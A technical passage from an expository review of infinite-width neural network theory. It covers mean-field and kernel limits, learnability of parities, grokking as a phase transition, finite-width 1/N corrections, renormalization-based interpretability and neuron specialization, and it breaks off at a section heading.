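Any value of γ below 1 leads to the kernel limit, but values close to 1 approach it slowly. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, call γ = 1 the critical value. At this value, the fit to the data, the preference for small weights and the random spread of the neurons all have comparable influence. Training changes the layer along a few directions and leaves the many others random, so a typical mean-field neuron is partly learned and partly random. When γ is above 1, in what Vaintrob and Hänni call the over-rich regime, the random spread becomes negligible.

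In deep networks the movement of individual weights is a poor guide to whether features change. A neuron in a later hidden layer adds up N activations from the layer before and divides by √N. If its N weights each move by only 1/√N, but in a coordinated direction, its input still changes by a fixed amount. Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023), in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, therefore start from three requirements on the network as a whole. Activations should begin at a moderate size, predictions should change at a finite rate, and hidden activations should change at a finite rate too. They find that the last requirement fixes the output scale at the equivalent of γ = 1. (Their own exponent is half as large, and the quantity they write as γ₀ is a separate constant.)

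The maximal update parametrization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced, is a set of rules for initial weights and learning rates that meets these requirements in deep networks. Networks of different widths train alike under μP, so engineers mainly use it for tuning, finding a good learning rate on a small network and then using that rate for a large one.

In *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) started from an image network of width 64 and widened it by either the NTK rule or μP, keeping everything else unchanged. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After a few passes through the data, wider networks had a higher test loss under the NTK rule and a lower one under μP.

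At width 64 the two rules gave exactly the same network. A single network therefore has no limit of its own, because it belongs to many families of networks that grow apart as width increases. This supports Dmitry's view in *Mean field sequence* that it makes sense to ask which limit better describes a particular mechanism, but not whether a real model is in the kernel or the mean-field regime. In his examples, handwritten digit recognition looks like the kernel limit, and mean-field theory explains modular addition.

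### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

The difference matters most for tasks in which a network has to find a few relevant inputs among many. One example is learning the parity of a chosen set of k input bits. If each bit is +1 or −1, the parity is the product of the k bits, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1.

A small network can compute the parity of k chosen bits because parity depends only on their sum, which has k+1 possible values. About k+1 ReLU neurons that take this sum as input, each with its own threshold, can produce the zigzag that alternates between +1 and −1, so a dozen neurons are enough for 10 bits.

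A kernel method, by contrast, needs far more examples, because training cannot align its neurons with the relevant bits. There are about 10.3 billion ways to choose 10 bits out of 50, and the corresponding parities are uncorrelated over random inputs. Given n examples, a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of n functions K(x, x_j), which do not depend on the labels. Weighted sums of these functions can match at most n uncorrelated targets perfectly, or more of them partially. The kernel treats all input bits alike, so on average it can explain at most a fraction n/10.3 billion of the variance of any one parity. Explaining half of the variance therefore takes more than 5 billion examples.

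If k stays fixed as the total number of bits d grows, the required number of examples grows polynomially, roughly as d^k, but if k grows in proportion to d, the number of examples grows faster than any polynomial. Vaintrob and Hänni cite proofs of such lower bounds and contrast them with the mean-field limit at γ = 1. In that limit, Bayesian learning needs only polynomially many examples for any target that a polynomial-size network of the same fixed depth can approximate. This theorem is covered in the next section.

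That comparison concerns Bayesian learning and does not show that gradient descent finds the solution. Large parities are hard for gradient descent too, since getting some of the bits right barely reduces the error. A fairer test is a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, in which each term helps the network find the next one. Dmitry cites these "ladder polynomials" as targets that SGD is known to learn but that kernel methods need exponentially many examples to learn. He also notes that on modular addition, kernel methods have so far only memorized the training examples.

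### Neurons trained alone

The self-consistency equation makes a directly testable prediction. If we freeze a trained network and train one new neuron to reduce the network's remaining error, the new neuron should end up as a random draw from the distribution of the network's own neurons.

In 2026 Dmitry tried this on a two-layer network with two inputs and a bounded activation function. Each neuron has two incoming weights, so it can be plotted as a point in a plane. After ordinary joint training, the points formed a cloverleaf, whereas a network in the kernel limit would have kept its round Gaussian cloud. He then trained 2,048 new neurons from random starting points, each one alone against the frozen network. Together they formed the same cloverleaf, and a network built from them reached a very similar loss.

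Neurons trained only on the leftover error can rebuild the whole function. In the toy problem, the leftover error is 0.445, but neurons that settle independently in response to it have an average product of 0.555, which is the full output of the original network. In a self-consistent solution, the leftover error is exactly large enough to hold the neurons in place against the noise and the penalty on large weights.

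Dmitry also ran a control with the wrong background, a network closer to a Gaussian process. The new neurons did not line up with that background's distribution, so the match in the main experiment was not automatic. The evidence is still modest because it consists of a visual match and a similar loss in a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, which is the easiest case for the theory.

Huang and Deng report that, under certain technical conditions, the joint distribution of N neurons trained with added noise approaches N independent draws from ρ*. After long training, the gap per neuron is at most of order 1/N, measured by relative entropy (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). But the total gap over N neurons can stay constant as N grows, so the neurons may still be slightly coordinated across the whole layer. The modular addition network in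 the previous section seems to have had some of this coordination, so treating its neurons as independent would predict the right function but overestimate its error.

### How independent neurons can form a circuit

The neurons can still work together as a circuit because they are independent only given the background, which can contain all the organization that a circuit requires.

Informally, we can picture each neuron as having a job. Suppose a network has to compute "(A and B) or (C and D)" from four yes-or-no inputs. In the first hidden layer, some neurons detect A and B together, and the rest detect C and D together. Neurons in the next layer take input from both groups and become active if either group is active. Apart from noise, the weight between two neurons depends only on their jobs.

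If the jobs in a first layer of 1,000 neurons are assigned by independent coin tosses, each group will have about 500 members, give or take 16. The next layer receives almost the same signal whichever neurons have which job, so the circuit works without coordination between individual neurons. Training instead coordinates the whole population by determining, through the self-consistency equation, which jobs exist, how common each one is, and how they connect.

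The formal theory uses kernels instead of jobs. Vaintrob and Hänni describe each layer by its feature kernel, which is the product of a neuron's activations on two inputs, averaged over the layer's neurons. This kernel determines a Gaussian distribution for the inputs to neurons in the next layer, and the fit to the data then reweights that distribution. Unlike the NTK, the feature kernel depends on the labels. If the equations have more than one solution, the limit is a mixture in which the neurons are independent only within each solution.

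If a mechanism works this way, it is best explained by the roles neurons play, and looking for the meaning of one particular neuron is a mistake, since any other neuron with the same role could replace it. This kind of explanation fails when only one neuron has a given role, because there is no group of neurons to average over.

### Whether infinite-width theory ignores the data

Critics of this approach object that infinite-width results hold for any data. A theorem that applies to both photographs and random noise cannot explain structure that a network develops only when it learns from photographs.

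This is correct for the kernel limit. One can write down K before seeing any labels, and the labels affect only the weights in a linear regression. The parity example shows how limiting this is. Any structure in such a network's hidden layer comes from the architecture and the random initialization.

It is wrong about the mean-field limit, because the target y(x) appears in the potential Ψ, so changing the target changes the distribution of neurons. In the toy problem, changing the target from 1 to 0 reduces the correlation between a and w from 0.445 to 0. For modular addition, Dmitry reports that Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived the trigonometric solution from a mean-field analysis without assuming it.

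A narrower form of the objection holds, because the self-consistency equation is the same for every dataset. It explains how structure in the data becomes structure in the neurons, but not why the data have that structure. The most widely used result of the theory, the μP rules for learning rates, does not refer to the data. Researchers can solve the equation for modular addition because they can write the target as a formula. Nobody has such a formula for language, so a mean-field account of a language model would also need a theory of which regularities in text matter.

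## Mean-field predictions compared with trained networks

The mean-field equations describe a distribution of neurons, which researchers can work out for a few tasks. For modular addition, it consists of the same cosine waves that other researchers found by reverse-engineering trained networks. The match is less complete for sparse parity, where a trained network relies on a few neurons. A more general theorem covers many tasks, but it concerns which functions a network can learn, not how the network computes them.

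### Fourier waves from symmetry

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) analyses modular addition in a network like Gromov's, with squared activations and one output for each possible answer. The network learns by gradient descent with added noise of strength σ² and weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. After enough training, its weights are a random draw from the Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution of random networks reweighted by how well they fit the data.

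In the infinite-width limit, the neurons' input weights follow the self-consistency equation from the previous section. Solving it requires knowing the remaining error, which could be any function of the p² input pairs. Rubin and colleagues use the symmetries of the task to reduce this error to a single number.

Relabeling the first input a as a+1 and every answer c as c+1 leaves the task unchanged. It also leaves the training unchanged, because no input or answer has a special place in the network. The similarity between two input pairs, averaged over neurons, therefore stays the same when both pairs shift by the same amount. A kernel with this property multiplies each wave in a and b by its own constant, without mixing waves of different frequencies, and that constant determines how well the network learns the wave. The task and training also stay the same if we multiply both inputs and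 the answer by the same nonzero number. If p is prime, such a multiplication can turn any nonzero frequency into any other, so all waves with the same frequency in a as in b share one constant. The target is a sum of only these waves, so the network learns them all equally well, and the remaining error is the target times a number Δ between 0 and 1.

Now take one frequency, and let Φ be the squared size of its wave in a neuron's weights for a. (At the most probable points, the wave in the weights for b has the same size.) The negative log probability is proportional to p times

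$$E(\Phi)=\Phi-u\Delta^2\Phi^2+\tfrac q3\Phi^3.$$

The first term comes from weight decay. The second is the reward for reducing the error, where u is proportional to 1/σ⁴ and so grows as the noise falls. A squared neuron gets its information about a+b from the product of its two waves. Halving the size of both waves therefore cuts the penalty to a quarter but the reward to a sixteenth, so when the waves are weak, the penalty exceeds the reward. Rubin and colleagues added the last term because, with squared activations, the reward would otherwise outgrow weight decay and the weights would grow without limit. They chose a form that keeps the frequencies separate, and report similar qualitative results with a more natural one.

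E always has a minimum at Φ = 0. When uΔ² reaches 2√(q/3), E has a second minimum of equal depth at Φ = √(3/q). A neuron at the second minimum has cosines in its weights for a and b, with some phases α and β respectively. The theory averages over the output weights, but we can recover them because the best output weight for answer c is proportional to the correlation between the neuron's activation and the remaining error, which works out to cos(kc+α+β). These input and output weights match Gromov's, and their phases follow his rule.

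The equation does not explain why trained neurons mostly have only one frequency. The frequencies don't interact in this equation, so a neuron can have several. If large waves are rare, two in the same neuron will be rarer still, but where large waves are common, the equation predicts neurons with mixed frequencies.

### The jump, and what it says about memorizing

Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy after a long period in which a network does well only on its training examples. Rubin and colleagues explain it as a first-order phase transition, like the condensation of water vapour. At high noise, all neurons fluctuate around zero and the network behaves like a kernel method. Its kernel gives equal weight to all (p−1)² waves that vary with both inputs, including those that belong to other rules such as a+2b. The network therefore needs on the order of p² examples, roughly the whole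 addition table.

As the noise falls, the second minimum becomes as deep as the first and some neurons jump to it. Each jump reduces Δ, which makes jumping less favourable for the remaining neurons, so only a fraction of them jump. Similarly, each droplet that condenses from a vapour lowers the pressure that drives further condensation. At still lower noise, the minimum at zero becomes negligible.

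Rubin and colleagues solved the equations numerically for p = 401 and N = 1,000. The mixed phase began at a noise strength σ² of about 0.227 and ended at about 0.175, while Δ fell from 1 to about 0.7. Solving the formula for E by hand gives nearly the same values. The two minima become equally deep at σ² = 0.236. Below that value, uΔ² must stay constant, so Δ is proportional to σ² and equals 0.74 at σ² = 0.175.

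This calculation is less like grokking than the title suggests. The training data includes all p² pairs, so there are no unseen pairs to generalize to. Before the transition, Δ is close to 1, so the network has not memorized the training pairs either. The equations describe a jump from learning almost nothing to learning the Fourier solution. Interpreting this as a jump from memorizing to generalizing requires the separate argument that the kernel needs the whole table. Grokking also usually refers to a change during training, whereas these equations compare the final states of networks trained at different noise levels.

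Rubin and colleagues support the modular addition theory by pointing out that it agrees with Gromov's experiments. Their own trained networks learned a different task, with 150 random numbers as input and a target that depends on a single weighted sum s of them:

$$y=s-0.3\,(s^3-3s).$$

Here the theory predicts how strongly a neuron's weights overlap with the weights that define s. Below a critical value of the reward strength, the overlaps form a single peak around 0. At the critical value, further peaks appear near 1 and −1. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks with 700 neurons each on 3,000 examples, giving 140,000 overlaps to compare with the predicted distribution. They then repeated the experiment while scaling up the width, the number of inputs and the amount of data together.

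The theory agreed well with the trained networks up to the transition, and the agreement improved with scale. In the experimental settings, the critical value corresponds to σ² = 0.18, and the networks began to learn the cubic part of the target at about that noise level. Close to the transition, they still deviated visibly from the theory, as expected at finite size. This is a strong test because the theory predicted a whole distribution and the location of a jump, but it covers only the onset of feature learning, not the state of the network long after it.

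The experiment also shows that moving its neurons lets the network learn from fewer examples. A fixed kernel gives equal weight to all cubic functions of 150 inputs, so it would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part of the target, whereas the trained networks began to learn it from 3,000. The linear part is easy to learn, and learning it turns some neurons towards s, which lets them represent the cubic part. Rubin and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this changes how the required number of examples grows with the number of inputs.

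### Sparse parity with 512 neurons

In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after the onset. They trained networks with N = 512 ReLU neurons on the parity of 4 bits out of 35, again with added noise, using between 10 and 10,000 examples. They divided the output by √N, so the infinite-width limit of these networks is a kernel method. "Mean field" in their title refers to an approximation at N = 512 that treats neurons as independent draws from one shared distribution, each responding only to the average output of the others.

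They compared the trained networks with three theories, each of which leaves out more than the one above it.

| Description | What it keeps | Test error as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | All interactions between neurons | Drops steeply past a critical size |
| Mean field with adjustable penalties | Independent neurons, and a separate penalty for each input bit | Drops steeply at nearly the same size |
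| Plain mean field | Independent neurons, and the same penalty for every bit | Starts to drop at roughly the right size, but much too slowly |
| Kernel limit | Neurons that keep their initial distribution | Improves smoothly, with no transition |

The plain mean-field theory thus predicts when feature learning begins, but not most of what the network gains from it. In the trained network, only 9 of the 512 neurons became strongly correlated with the parity. These nine had much larger weights on the four relevant bits than on the other 31. Göring and colleagues attribute this to feedback during training, in which neurons that happen to start better aligned receive larger updates and align further. These neurons also reduce the remaining error, so weight decay dominates in the less aligned neurons and keeps their weights small.

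Their improved theory imitates the feedback. The penalty on each input bit depends on how much the neurons currently use that bit, so a useful bit becomes cheaper and the neurons use it more. This also changes how much noise the network can tolerate. In the plain theory, the noise variance at which learning can start falls as 1/√(dk), where d is the number of bits and k the number of relevant ones. With adjustable penalties it falls only as 1/√k. For 35 bits the difference is a factor of about 6, apart from constants. (The proof assumes unlimited data and a small initial preference for the relevant bits.)

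The improved theory fits well, but the trained networks had the same penalty on every bit throughout, so the theory describes a different learner with similar results. The fit makes it likely that the earlier theory lacked the selection of input bits, but the improved theory does not derive that selection from the network's own equations. Göring and colleagues also note that their method may work best on tasks with few relevant inputs, like this one.

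Their explanation for the plain theory's failure, that a shared distribution pushes all neurons to align in the same average way, is incomplete. In the mixed phase that Rubin and colleagues describe, all neurons also come from one distribution, but it has several peaks, so some neurons specialize and the rest don't.

Having only nine specialized neurons is a problem for any theory that treats neurons as independent. If each neuron specialized independently, a network with nine specialized neurons on average would typically have between six and twelve. The parity part of its output would then vary by about a third, unless the neurons compensated by adjusting to one another. The averaging error is then about 1/√9 rather than 1/√512, because only neurons that share a role average out.

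### The cost of a function per neuron

Vaintrob and Hänni ask whether a very wide mean-field network learns the same functions as a narrower one. An infinitely wide network might use its unlimited neurons in ways that no finite network could imitate. If so, describing it would reveal little about real networks.

They measure the difficulty of a target y by how unlikely a random network is to fit it. Draw all the weights of a width-N network from their initial distribution, and let P_N(loss ≤ ε) be the probability that the untrained network already has a mean squared error of at most ε. This probability shrinks exponentially with width, and the reduced entropy is the rate:

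$$s_\infty(y,\varepsilon)=\limsup_{N\to\infty}\;-\frac1N\log P_N(\text{loss}\le\varepsilon).$$

The limsup equals the ordinary limit when that limit exists. For example, suppose every activation is 1 on every input, so that the output is the average of N random output weights, and the target is the constant 1. For an error of at most 0.01, the average must be at least 0.9. With standard Gaussian weights, this has a probability of about e^(−0.405N), so the reduced entropy is 0.405. The probability is tiny for a wide network, but its negative logarithm divided by N stays close to 0.405 as the width grows.

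Every function of d bits has a finite reduced entropy, because a large enough network can memorize all 2^d inputs. The question is which functions have a small one, where small means bounded by a fixed power of d. The theorem states that for mean-field networks of fixed depth, the following are equivalent, with "polynomial" meaning bounded by such a power:

1. The infinitely wide network learns the target from polynomially many examples.
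2. A network of polynomial width learns it from polynomially many examples.
3. Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with a small error.
4. The reduced entropy of the target is polynomial.

The third statement does not refer to learning. If a small enough network can do a task, Bayesian learning at infinite width will find a function that does it, but it cannot learn any task that a polynomial-width network cannot do.

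### Cloning and subsampling

The proof has to show that small networks imply a low reduced entropy, and vice versa. The first direction uses cloning. Replacing each neuron in a network of W neurons per layer with m copies gives a network of width N = Wm. Rescaling the weights between groups of copies by 1/√m makes the wide network compute exactly the same function as the original.

A random network doesn't need to match these weights exactly, which would almost never happen. If the copies in a group behave identically, a neuron in the next layer responds only to the sum of its weights from that group, and the differences between those weights can stay random. So at most d+W+1 numbers per neuron have to be close to a particular value. With W = 20 and d = 50, that is 71 numbers, even in a network of width 10,000 where a neuron has 10,000 incoming weights. The improbability per neuron therefore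 stays bounded as N grows, which is what a low reduced entropy means.

The other direction is to start from the infinitely wide solution and pick a limited number of neurons at random. With one hidden layer, the smaller network's output is an average of independent draws, so the probability of a large error falls exponentially with the number of neurons. This makes it possible to control the error on every input at once. If each neuron's contribution lies between −1 and 1, about 8,000 neurons are enough to be within 0.1 of the infinite average on all 2^50 inputs, with 99 percent probability.

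In deeper networks, a neuron in the second hidden layer takes input from infinitely many others, and a small sample of neurons has to reproduce that input. Vaintrob and Hänni call a direction of a layer's feature kernel active if its variance is above a cutoff λ₀, and lazy otherwise. The variances sum to at most 1, so there are at most 1/λ₀ active directions. The sampled neurons keep their learned values in the active directions.

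In the lazy directions, the proof replaces the learned values with fresh draws from the initial distribution. This changes the average of a smooth function of the neuron's values by at most a constant times √λ₀, because the data barely affect any single lazy direction. With λ₀ = 0.0001, for example, there are at most 10,000 active directions and √λ₀ is 0.01. The proof can't set the lazy directions to zero, because together they add a noticeable amount of randomness to each neuron, which affects the output of a nonlinear activation.

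This gives a network of polynomial width that agrees with the infinitely wide one on every input, up to a chosen tolerance. Generalization follows because the number of such networks is limited. With polynomially many examples, all of them have training error close to their test error, and so does the infinitely wide network, because one of them approximates it on every input.

### How far the theorem reaches

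The inputs are strings of d bits, all equally likely, and the network is fully connected. Text is also discrete, but only a tiny fraction of possible strings occur in it, and transformers have attention. The activation function must be bounded, which excludes ReLU but allows a version of it that levels off at some large value.

Depth is a more serious restriction, because the exponents in the bounds grow in proportion to the number of layers. If each layer contributed a factor of d², for instance, the bound with 50 bits would be about 6 million for two layers and about 10^34 for ten. The theorem as it stands is therefore of no practical use for a network as deep as a language model.

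The theorem also covers only Bayesian learning, and Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that ordinary training finds the same solutions. They leave widths that are finite but larger than polynomial to a companion paper.

### From the same function to the same mechanism

The theorem requires only that some small network computes the target, and for many targets several do. It therefore does not show that a small trained network works in the same way as its infinitely wide counterpart, or justify attributing a mechanism derived from the mean-field equations to the small network.

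A network with several layers can compute the parity of four bits in different ways. One network can multiply x₁ by x₂ and x₃ by x₄, and then multiply the results. Another can start with x₁x₃ and x₂x₄, and a third with x₁x₄ and x₂x₃. All three give the same output on every input, but their hidden layers represent different products. The infinitely wide solution might contain neurons for all six products, in which case it would describe none of the three networks correctly.

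The theorem guarantees agreement on every input only between the infinitely wide network and a small network that the proof constructs. For a small network that learns from data, it guarantees only a low average error.

The proof gives some support to the more hopeful view. Cloning carries the mechanism of any small network over to a wide one, and subsampling preserves the active directions of every layer as well as the output, so mechanisms can exist at both widths. Whether learning selects the same one remains open, and the definition of reduced entropy suggests why it might not. Suppose two mechanisms for a task have reduced entropies of 2.0 and 2.1 per neuron. Ignoring smaller corrections, Bayesian learning favours the one with lower reduced entropy by a factor of e^(0.1N). At N = 20 that is about 7 to 1, so some networks would use the other mechanism. At N = 1,000 it is e^100 to 1, and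 practically none would.

The evidence from particular tasks is mixed. For modular addition with squared activations, gradient descent and the mean-field equations give the same cosines, but the task has so much symmetry that few other solutions seem natural. The parity network gives reason for caution because its mechanism depends on only nine neurons, so it isn't the average behaviour of a large population.

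### Networks of different widths side by side

A more direct approach is to train networks of several widths and compare them. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) did this for a range of architectures and datasets, using scalings that preserve feature learning. In the main comparisons, the networks trained on fresh data throughout. Early in training, wide networks of different widths had the same loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test inputs, which is a closer match than equal accuracy because equally accurate networks can err on different inputs. On CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, the agreement lasted throughout training at realistic widths.

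The internal representations and the distributions of the neurons' inputs were also consistent across large widths. Mean-field theory predicts this coarse kind of agreement. It makes a shared mechanism more plausible, but networks can match in these respects and still differ in a circuit of only a few neurons. Testing for a shared circuit would require making the same internal change, such as removing a feature, in networks of different widths and comparing the effects.

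The differences between widths were systematically larger on harder tasks, including language modelling and the large image collection ImageNet, and later in training. Part of the difference was random variation from the initial weights. This part shrank in inverse proportion to width, and averaging the outputs of several networks removed it. But averages of narrow networks still performed worse than one wide network, so narrow networks also depart from the infinite-width description in a consistent direction on these tasks.

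## Finite-width corrections and where they stop working

Averages of narrow networks still perform worse than one wide network, so part of the gap between finite and infinite width is systematic. Researchers can try to calculate that part and add it to the infinite-width prediction. Effective theory takes this approach. It keeps the few quantities that matter at a chosen scale and summarizes the rest, as the ideal gas law does for a gas.

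Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book that grew out of research with Boris Hanin, apply this approach to deep networks. They write the probability distribution of a network's output f as a series in 1/N:

$$p(f)=p_\infty(f)+\frac{p_1(f)}{N}+\frac{p_2(f)}{N^2}+\dots$$

The first term is the kernel limit, in which hidden representations do not change during training. The book calculates the second term and drops the rest.

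### The first correction to a Gaussian

Before training, the output of an infinitely wide network is Gaussian over random draws of the weights, so its mean and covariance determine everything else about it. Cumulants of third and higher order measure the departure from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. At finite width the third-order cumulant is also zero, because flipping the sign of every output weight flips the output and gives an equally likely network. The leading correction is therefore the fourth-order cumulant:

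$$\kappa_4=\mathbb E[f^4]-3\,\mathbb E[f^2]^2.$$

For a two-layer ReLU network with N hidden neurons, standard Gaussian weights and an input of length 1, κ₄ is 15/N times the squared variance of the output. This factor is 0.15 for 100 neurons and 0.0015 for 10,000.

The correction comes from the hidden layer. If we fix the hidden activations, the output is exactly Gaussian, and its variance is the average squared activation. With 100 neurons, this average typically varies by about 22 percent from one random network to the next. The output across networks is therefore a mixture of narrower and wider Gaussians, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian and makes κ₄ positive.

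In a deeper network, the neurons in the next layer tend to be large or small together because they all add up the same activations. At infinite width they become independent. Roberts and Yaida call such dependences interactions, and argue that representation learning needs them. In their theory, training at infinite width involves only the output and its first derivatives with respect to the weights. At order 1/N the second and third derivatives enter too, so the neural tangent kernel can change in response to the data. Feature learning is then a small correction, whereas in the mean-field limit it is present even at infinite width.

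### Depth against width

Adding layers makes the correction larger. Suppose that every layer of a ReLU network has N neurons, and that the scale of the initial weights keeps the signal's squared size (the sum of the squared activations) constant on average. In any one network, each layer still multiplies the squared size by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/N. After L layers, the variance of the squared size, relative to its squared mean, is

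$$\Big(1+\frac5N\Big)^L-1\;\approx\;\frac{5L}{N}.$$

The approximation on the right is what a series in 1/N gives if we stop at the first correction.

| Layers | Width | L/N | First correction | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 5 | about 130 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With a hundred layers, the infinite-width approximation still holds at width 10,000 but fails at width 100. At width 100, a typical network's squared signal is about 8 percent of the average, because a few networks with enormous signals keep the average up, so a description of the average network fits hardly any actual network.

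Roberts and Yaida find that the ratio L/N controls the expansion in general, and they distinguish three regimes. As L/N goes to zero, the infinite-width description is adequate. When L/N is small but not zero, neurons interact, and the first correction describes the networks accurately. When L/N is large, networks behave chaotically and differ so much from one another that no effective description exists. Roberts and Yaida estimate an optimal ratio at the border of the useful regime, and show that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, move this border towards deeper networks.

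They expect the first correction to be quantitatively accurate for most networks in practical use, because these have small ratios. They checked the formulas numerically but chose not to publish the plots, so the book does not show the evidence.

### Estimating one network's output without running it

The results so far describe random draws of the weights, whereas interpretability research usually concerns a network whose weights are known. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (2026), presents an algorithm for a network with known weights. It uses those weights to estimate the network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running the network on any input.

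The algorithm follows the distribution of activations through the layers. Each input coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes means and covariances by simple exact rules. The activation function is harder to handle, so the algorithm treats the incoming distribution as nearly Gaussian. For example, ReLU turns a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s into a variable with mean about 0.4s. The next weight matrix combines these means, and the process repeats until the output. A more accurate version also tracks third- and fourth-order cumulants.

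If K is the highest order tracked, the mean squared error at fixed depth falls as 1/N^K. Wu and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for polynomial activation functions and confirmed the rate in ReLU networks. They conjecture that the error at depth L is at most a constant times (L/N)^K, where L/N is again the ratio from Roberts and Yaida. The measured errors grew with depth roughly as conjectured.

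At width 256, with equal computation, the best versions were about 1,000 times more accurate than random sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more accurate for four. With eight layers, they were less accurate than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. L/N is only 3 percent for that network, so a small ratio doesn't guarantee that another correction is worth the extra computation. The constant multiplying L/N also matters. In the calculation above, the expansion parameter was 5L/N, which is 16 percent for the same network. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse.

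Counting powers of 1/N requires care when a neuron is repeated. The covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√N, so its higher powers soon become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink with width. In an ablation, Wu and colleagues left out the steps that handle repeated neurons separately, and the error stopped falling with width.

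The method is particularly good for rare events. In one test, the final activation was 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the expected output was a small probability. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method's relative error stayed below 30 percent even for probabilities near 1 in 570,000, where that many samples would almost always give an estimate of zero.

This is strong evidence that finite-width corrections can describe an individual network, but only a random one. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this limit to training, which can make specific higher-order deviations from a Gaussian much more important, so the algorithm would need some form of advice about which ones to track. One idea is to treat the weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, though the researchers don't think it works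 quite as stated.

The result also isn't human-readable. For a layer of 256 neurons, the means and covariances come to about 33,000 numbers, compared with 65,536 weights. By the standard of the first section, the description is accurate but not much simpler than the network.

### Renormalization

Renormalization is a systematic way to decide which details a simpler description can omit. Each step removes some fine detail, usually by averaging over it, and then adjusts the remaining quantities so that the description still gives the right large-scale behaviour. Repeating the step shows which properties grow, shrink or stay the same. Physicists call these properties relevant, irrelevant and marginal.

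For example, the contributions of 1,024 random neurons can be summed by repeatedly adding them in pairs and dividing each result by √2 to keep the variance constant. The first round leaves 512 numbers, and ten rounds leave one. Each round halves the fourth-order cumulant and multiplies any nonzero mean by √2. For a single ReLU neuron's contribution, the ratio of the fourth-order cumulant to the squared variance is 15, so the final ratio is 15/1,024, the same 15/N as before. This departure from a Gaussian is irrelevant in the technical sense. A mean of 0.1, barely noticeable in a single neuron, grows to 3.2.

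*Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) applies the same classification to finite-width corrections. Increasing the width suppresses them, but a marginal or weakly relevant correction can remain active across many scales. In some cases the procedure fails altogether. *Viability of perturbative expansion for quantum field theories on neurons* (2025) finds that in networks built to imitate physical fields, the 1/N corrections include terms that depend on the field's finest resolution. Adjusting the theory's basic parameters cannot absorb these terms, so the expansion converges only under restricted conditions.

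### The scale-aware interpretability agenda

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* proposes to build interpretability tools on renormalization. Such a tool would take a network's features, a behaviour to preserve and an error budget, and return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they matter for the behaviour, with a bound on the influence of everything it left out. Separation of scales makes this bound possible, because it means that changes confined to the discarded details can alter the chosen behaviour by only a small, known amount.

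This is a much stronger requirement than good average reconstruction. A feature that is active on only one input in 10,000 has so little variance that a ranking by variance would discard it, even if it triggers a harmful action. The agenda lists a related failure mode, in which a feature shrinks at every step of the procedure but still decisively affects large-scale behaviour.

No one has yet demonstrated a guarantee of this kind for a realistic trained network. The agenda's two main products, a toy model of renormalization in networks and a general tool for real ones, are still only planned. The existing evidence consists mostly of parallels. In diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, the noise level acts as a scale because noise hides textures before it hides overall composition. Large sparse autoencoders split one "scientist" feature into features for individual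 scientists. These examples show coarse and fine structure in networks and tools, but they do not bound the effect of ignoring the fine structure.

It is also unclear what "scale" should mean inside a network. In a physical system, scale can be distance or energy, while candidates for a language model include the length of a stretch of text and patterns of activation ordered by variance. The agenda explicitly excludes width as a scale, because changing it does not simplify the description of a given network.

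### When a few neurons do the work

An expansion in 1/N assumes that no single neuron matters much. Suppose one neuron in a network with the 1/N factor produces a fixed share of the output, however large N is. Its output weight must then grow in proportion to N. The neuron is only 1/N of the population, so it disappears from the limiting distribution, but its contribution to the output remains. The mismatch between the network and the average over that distribution therefore does not shrink as N grows. The parity network in the previous section, with its nine specialized neurons, was a milder case.

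Teacher-student theory shows how neurons come to specialize. A teacher network with random weights labels the data, and a student network of the same shape learns from the labels. Because the teacher's weights are known, researchers can check whether a student neuron has learned to imitate a particular teacher neuron. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs d, when the number of training examples grows as d² and is therefore comparable to the number of weights.

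With too little data, an optimal student performs no better than a kernel method, and its neurons don't match individual teacher neurons. Past a critical amount of data, the student's neurons specialize and begin to recover the teacher's weights. In networks with several layers, each layer has its own transition, and the layers closest to the input specialize first. Neurons within a layer also specialize at different amounts of data, so over some range, a neuron-by-neuron description would be right for some neurons and wrong for others in the same layer.

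Specialization greatly affects performance. For d = 150, Barbier and colleagues compared a student of 75 neurons with a model of 33,750 neurons whose incoming weights stayed random. The optimally trained student did better, even though the random-weight model had about three times as many adjustable weights as the student had in total. The student's runs started close to the teacher's weights, so they show the best achievable error rather than the error ordinary training would reach. In other experiments, practical algorithms sometimes got stuck in unspecialized solutions, depending on the type of teacher. Huang and Deng caution that whether specialization begins with a sharp transition depends on the model.

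The assumption that neurons remain almost interchangeable fails here, but other limiting descriptions are still possible. Barbier and colleagues also derived their predictions in a limit where width, inputs and data grow together.

### Solutions that small corrections cannot reach

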